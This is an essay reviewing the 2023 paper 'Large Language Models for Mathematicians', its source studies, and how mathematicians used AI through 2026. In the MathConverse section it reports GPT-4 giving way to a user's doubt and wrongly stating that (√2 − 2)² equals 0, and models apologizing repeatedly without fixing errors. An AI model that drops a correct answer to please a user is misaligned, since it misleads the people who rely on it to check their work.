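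Most answers had only one rater. A second person reviewed fewer than ten from each dataset, because the researchers chose to use their limited time to test more prompts. The risk that a single rater will miss errors is visible in the lists of ChatGPT's best and worst answers in Frieder and colleagues' preprint of the study. One of the three best answers from Grad-Text is a proof that an intersection of topologies is a topology. In it, ChatGPT claims that the intersection of any collection of open sets is open. This is guaranteed only for finite collections. For example, the open intervals (−1/n, 1/n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on have only the point 0 in common, and {0} is not open in the real line.

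Another answer on these lists has the wrong final number. ChatGPT had to finish counting the solutions of cos(x/4) = cos x between 0 and 24π, and it answered 8, but there are 20. The solutions are the 14 multiples of 8π/5 in the interval and the 8 multiples of 8π/3, with 8π and 16π in both sets. If answers like these were among the best, some of the ratings are probably too high. A few such mistakes would hardly change an average over 709 prompts, but they could change an average over ten.

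### What mathematicians did with the models

The paper's evidence on collaborative writing comes from a study by Collins and colleagues, including Frieder and Lukasiewicz, because GHOSTS allowed no follow-up questions. In April 2023, the researchers asked volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, to prove theorems with a model's help. The 54 problems came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, and covered six undergraduate subjects. Participants used InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 without knowing which was which, with a different problem for each model and up to 20 messages per problem. The resulting dataset, MathConverse, has 261 rated exchanges from 25 entries. Some people may have taken part more than once, since the researchers stored no identifiers.

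Participants rated every answer from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. For correctness, 0 meant that the answer had no mathematical content, 1 that it was completely incorrect or nonsensical, and 6 that it was completely correct. For helpfulness, 0 meant that the answer was actively harmful, 3 that it was unlikely to help or hurt, and 6 that it was definitely helpful.

In more than 90 per cent of first messages, people asked for a definition, asked a general question related to the problem, pasted in the whole problem, or asked for a single step. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* lists definitions, general questions and proof steps as the most common uses but leaves out pasting in the whole problem. The paper advises against asking for a whole proof, so this omission makes users look more selective than they were. People with little experience of AI pasted in the whole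 problem more often than experienced users did, so they needed the advice most.

Correct answers were usually helpful, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.83. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the same person gave both ratings, and someone who wrongly believed an answer would probably also call it helpful. But one GPT-4 answer got a 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, and a 4 for helpfulness, because it had the structure of a correct proof and mentioned the rank–nullity theorem, which the proof could use. This supports asking for a sketch, provided the user can tell which parts to keep. Other answers were completely correct but too long-winded to be of much help.

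The results gave less support to the idea that a model will correct its errors when a user points them out. Collins and colleagues describe "frustration cycles", in which a participant kept correcting the model, and the model kept apologizing and giving another answer without the needed correction, until the participant gave up.

Three mathematicians on the team also questioned GPT-4 at length. William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to show that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no integer solutions when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 correctly observed that a must be odd, wrote a = 2k + 1, and expanded aⁿ as 1 + 2kn + 4s for some integer s. The equation then becomes 2 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ, but GPT-4 dropped a 1 and wrote 1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ. This error is easy to miss but serious, because it makes the left side odd, which seems to give the desired contradiction immediately. When asked to correct itself, GPT-4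 did not find the error. Each further attempt had a good overall strategy but a different algebraic mistake. GPT-4's failure to find its own error is a single case, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence in either study about whether a model can check a proof.

Questioning a correct answer could also lead to a wrong one. Wenda Li asked GPT-4 whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² is greater than 0. The value is about 0.34, and GPT-4 had treated it correctly before, but it apologized and said the value was 0. It returned to the right answer after a further question. A mathematician who uses a model as a co-author therefore can't assume that an objection is right because the model agrees with it.

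Hart's sessions also offer some evidence on brainstorming. He gave GPT-4 a theorem about how closely fractions can approximate an irrational number, and it suggested continued fractions, which he considered a completely reasonable start. It then needed an inequality that it couldn't prove, and asserted it without proof. Continued fractions are a standard tool for such problems, so the suggestion fits the paper's prediction that a model would propose standard ideas.

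The paper's warning about self-assessment goes a little beyond its source. Collins and colleagues found cases in which people who had doubted that they could solve a problem alone rated a wrong answer as completely correct, but they did not measure whether participants were right about having solved a problem. Their appendix reproduces three of these cases, with comments by Hart, but does not show how common such misjudgements were. The model's errors were a wrong degree for a polynomial, a claim of divisibility by 4 that holds only when n is even, and an assumption that a matrix must equal its own transpose.

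Participants' comments, collected about a month later, help to explain them. One participant admitted to often being too lazy to check long proofs. This person had also accepted a false error estimate from a model and noticed the mistake only when reviewing the whole conversation at the end. The same participant had asked HuggingChat, a free chatbot outside the study, for a reference to a theorem and got three, none of them correct. That anecdote is the only direct evidence in the two studies on searching for references.

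The authors expected brainstorming to help newcomers to a field most, but newcomers are also the least able to recognize a wrong answer. They can reduce this risk by asking for things they can look up in a textbook, such as the name of a theorem or a standard method.

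## How was the paper received, and how do its advice and forecast stand in 2026?

*Large Language Models for Mathematicians* drew little reaction. No mathematician appears to have published a review or reply, and most of its citations seem to be passing ones. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) call it a "short, high-level overview" of how models can help with routine academic tasks, but cite the GHOSTS study instead for GPT-4's actual performance. Frieder, Berner and Lukasiewicz wrote both papers, the later one with eleven others, so this citation is no sign of outside interest. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), on when to trust language models in automated reasoning, also lists the paper in its references.

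Two works on closely related subjects do not cite the paper. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, describe how the models work and how well they do mathematics. They cite Collins and colleagues' experiments, but neither the 2023 paper nor GHOSTS. This may be partly because they set aside the use of models as assistants, which is the 2023 paper's main subject. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, has no entry for Frieder in its bibliography either.

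### Who uses the models, and for what

By 2026 many mathematicians were using models in the ways the paper recommends. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October 2026, and 227 of them ticked the tasks they use AI for. The percentages in the middle column below come from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). The last column gives percentages of all 268, assuming that the other 41 do none of these things. This is roughly right, since most of them hardly use AI.

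| Task | Per cent of the 227 who answered | Per cent of all 268 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | 85 | 72 |
| Finding errors | 68 | 58 |
| Proving specific results | 54 | 46 |
| Writing whole proofs | 13 | 11 |

Respondents rarely use models for whole proofs, as the paper advised, but not necessarily because the models fail at them. One respondent thought a model could probably solve entire research problems but chose not to ask it to. Of those who rated the experience of using AI in their research, 54.8 per cent said they did not enjoy it.

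The sample is not representative. The three organizers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked colleagues elsewhere to forward the survey, and it also spread by word of mouth. Most respondents were in the United States, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey "an informal temperature check". Almost all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

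*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) gives another estimate. De Bie read all 152 new papers in arXiv's classical analysis and representation theory categories from 14 to 18 September 2026. In 53 of them (34.9 per cent), the authors stated that they had used AI for the mathematics. Another 8 mentioned only other uses, such as language or figures, 6 stated that they had used no AI, and 85 had no statement. The share of papers with AI-assisted mathematics is therefore between 35 per cent, if none of the 85 used it, and 91 per cent, if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35 per cent is probably too low. The count covers only one week and two fields, and it relies on authors to report their own use accurately.

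### Searching, brainstorming and checking

The evidence that models help with literature is still mostly anecdotal. The essay *Mathematics* (2025) describes a growing number of mathematicians who learned of useful work through ChatGPT. One author wrote to De Bie that AI had found an unnoticed link between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Such stories show that a model can find things its user has missed, but not how often it invents references or whether it overlooks little-cited work, a concern raised in the 2023 paper. As late as December 2024, Frieder and his co-authors wrote in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* that GHOSTS was the only dataset they knew of that investigated literature search even preliminarily. GHOSTS contains no prompts requesting a reference.

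Besides checking that a reference exists, the user has to check that the theorem's hypotheses hold in the case at hand. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, worries about passages in which a model invokes a theorem in a setting where it does not apply. For example, any analysis textbook confirms that every continuous function on a closed bounded interval has a maximum, but a proof that applies this theorem to 1/x on the open interval (0, 1) is wrong, because that function has no maximum there.

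Idrissi, an associate professor at Université Paris Cité, also asks models for approaches and counterexamples, and he is happy for a model to supply the key idea of a proof. For this kind of use, it is worth asking more than once. In the project behind *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 research mathematicians wrote test questions for language models. Four of the questions went unsolved in the fourth stage of testing, where each model had a single attempt at each question. Weaker models had solved two of those four in the second stage, where they had 20 attempts. A mathematician who asks for an idea once, gets a poor one and gives up may therefore have missed a better one. Asking again takes little effort if bad ideas are easy to recognize.

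To check a promising argument, Idrissi gives it to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models make related errors. Suppose each of three models misses a certain kind of mistake 20 per cent of the time. All three would miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases if their errors were independent, but in 20 per cent if they always missed it together. His approach fits the paper's advice that a reported error is useful but a report of no errors proves little. His main addition is to use several models, which few people could have done in early 2023.

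Tanswell and Berg doubt that human reading is a sufficient safeguard. They argue that a model's proof is harder to check than a person's, because mathematicians know from experience where people tend to go wrong, while a model's mistakes are unpredictable and hidden in fluent text. They add that people are bad at staying attentive when looking only for rare errors. They think better models would not remove the problem, since a record of correct proofs does not guarantee that the next one uses every concept as mathematicians do.

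Idrissi shares part of the worry. He is more suspicious of a model's argument than of one from a colleague whose work he knows, and he has seen a model surround one mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics. But he considers the models' reliability an empirical matter. He thinks that if evidence showed a system made fewer mistakes than people on some task, mathematicians should trust it more on that task, but keep auditing it in case an update or a new subject changes its performance. This seems the better position for everyday use. Tanswell and Berg's argument about the next proof also applies to human authors, whose past reliability is no guarantee either, although people share training and can question one another about what they mean.

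Models have made less progress as co-authors. Idrissi finds that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. Some mathematicians now write up what a model has proved, whereas Frieder and colleagues imagined the mathematician directing the proof and the model filling in parts. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had "a couple papers" of this kind and considered the results nice and good for a CV, but was not proud of them. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians, Etingof (2026) proposes that they use AI "in order to know more mathematics". That is a stricter standard than the 2023 paper's, because a user can obtain a correct proof without learning anything from it.

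### Proofs that a computer checks

The authors' hope for combining language models with proof assistants has come true on a scale they did not describe. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports that in February 2026, mathematicians working with Gauss, a model made by Math, Inc., finished formalizing and verifying the proofs for which Maryna Viazovska had received the Fields Medal in 2022.

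In November, the proof assistant Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and it implies precise estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude for about six weeks and proved a more general statement that implies the hypothesis. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, which members of the Lean community independently compiled and confirmed passes.

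Nobody had read and understood the whole argument when Lean accepted it. The 2023 advice that a mathematician must check what a model writes therefore needs a different form here. Lean checks the steps, and people check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and that the proof uses only acceptable axioms. This is much less to read than 17 million lines, but it still takes care. Suppose a formal theorem accidentally assumes that a function is continuous everywhere and also that it jumps at 0. No such function exists, so Lean would accept any conclusion about it. Tanswell and Berg raise this kind of objection to letting a model translate ordinary proofs into formal ones, since the model might change the theorem, add an assumption or make the argument circular. The danger is greatest for new work with many new definitions, and smaller for a famous conjecture with a short statement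 that many experts can inspect.

Some mathematicians now argue that if a model gives a proof in ordinary language that is beyond human understanding, they should throw it away and ask for a formalized one. Emily Riehl described this argument in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*. The 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 were more cautious. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, and they hold authors responsible for a paper's claims even if a computer has checked them.

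### The forecast

Frieder and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models were "not on a trajectory to replace mathematicians". Their main reason was that the models had trouble with exercises from Rudin's textbook. This was weak evidence for a forecast, because failure on an exercise shows what a model cannot do at the time, not whether models are improving. In the group's own tests, GPT-4 had clearly outperformed the ChatGPT of two months earlier.

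Their doubts were common at the time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, surveyed the field in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (2024) for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. He saw no evidence that machines were proving interesting deep conjectures by themselves and called the idea "science fiction" for the time being. Later events do not refute him, because he was describing the present and declined to speculate about the future, whereas Frieder and colleagues did make a claim about where things were heading.

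In May 2026 a language model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which says that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. Brandenberger and colleagues list what followed: ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science in August, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow in September, OpenAI's 700 solutions in October, and then the Riemann hypothesis.

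Well-informed people misjudged the pace of AI progress in mathematics until very late. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who considered mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a model producing a genuinely new idea. The blogger agreed but warned that this could change quickly, and compared AI to a graduate student early in their career. According to DeepTech, a month before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Terence Tao estimated that people and AI would settle it together around 2050.

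The paper's prediction that models would automate homework and single steps of research has held up much better. Exercises are no longer much of an obstacle. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* concluded that testing the best models with exercise-style questions based on published research had "reached its limits". For single steps of research, about half of those who described their AI use in the early-career survey have it prove specific results. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues used it for technical lemmas more often than they would have liked. Another pointed out a drawback that the 2023 paper had not considered. This respondent's first publication grew out of a simple but tedious calculation, passed on by an older student, that AI could now do easily. They urged mathematicians to keep giving such projects to doctoral students, because students learn from them.

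Three of the four authors returned to the larger question in December 2024 in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*. They distinguished assistants that talk with a mathematician from fully automated systems that produce theorems and theories with minimal human input. They called the automated systems "currently out of reach" and argued that developers would first need new kinds of data. Existing datasets mostly paired problems with solutions, and the authors wanted records of how mathematicians work, including the examples they try and the conjectures they form. A month later DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which had become much better at mathematics largely through rewards for correct final answers. That advance therefore did not require the kind of data the authors wanted, though such data might still help a model explain its ideas or choose problems.

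The same article also argued that mathematics was unlikely to become purely a search for proofs any time soon, because mathematicians do other work, such as finding the right definitions. That claim has held up better. The four authors do not appear to have published an updated view of the forecast.

Whether the forecast was wrong depends partly on this difference between proving theorems and the rest of the work. Models can now prove theorems that mathematicians could not. But Alpöge, a specialist, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and soon after the announcement mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began to write a version that people can read, as DeepTech reports. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) even calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says its real product is human understanding.

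The participants in the Harvard summit want universities to act on this difference. In the Harvard CMSA report, they write that universities have for decades hired and promoted mathematicians mainly for the theorems they prove. They recommend that departments give less weight to being first with a result, especially where AI can produce the argument with little effort, and also reward people who ask new questions, open research directions, explain difficult proofs or maintain formal libraries.

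Many younger mathematicians do not find this reassuring. Brandenberger and colleagues asked respondents whether they would still want a career in mathematics if its main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning the talks, surveys and textbooks through which a community comes to understand a proof. More than half said no, according to DeepTech. In the survey, 69.9 per cent said that over the previous months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. One respondent did not trust administrators to choose well between 2,000 dollars' worth of AI use for a professor and a postdoc at 40,000 dollars a year. A university could employ fewer mathematicians even if the models still could not do important parts of their work.

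Jacob Tsimerman doubts that those parts will remain beyond the models for long. He told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. By October 2026, Idrissi had seen little evidence in his own use that models could build a theory over time or decide which results should organize a paper. These views are compatible, because Idrissi describes the models he has used and Tsimerman predicts what later ones will do. After the errors of 2023 and early 2026, a current gap in the models' abilities is poor evidence that the gap will last.
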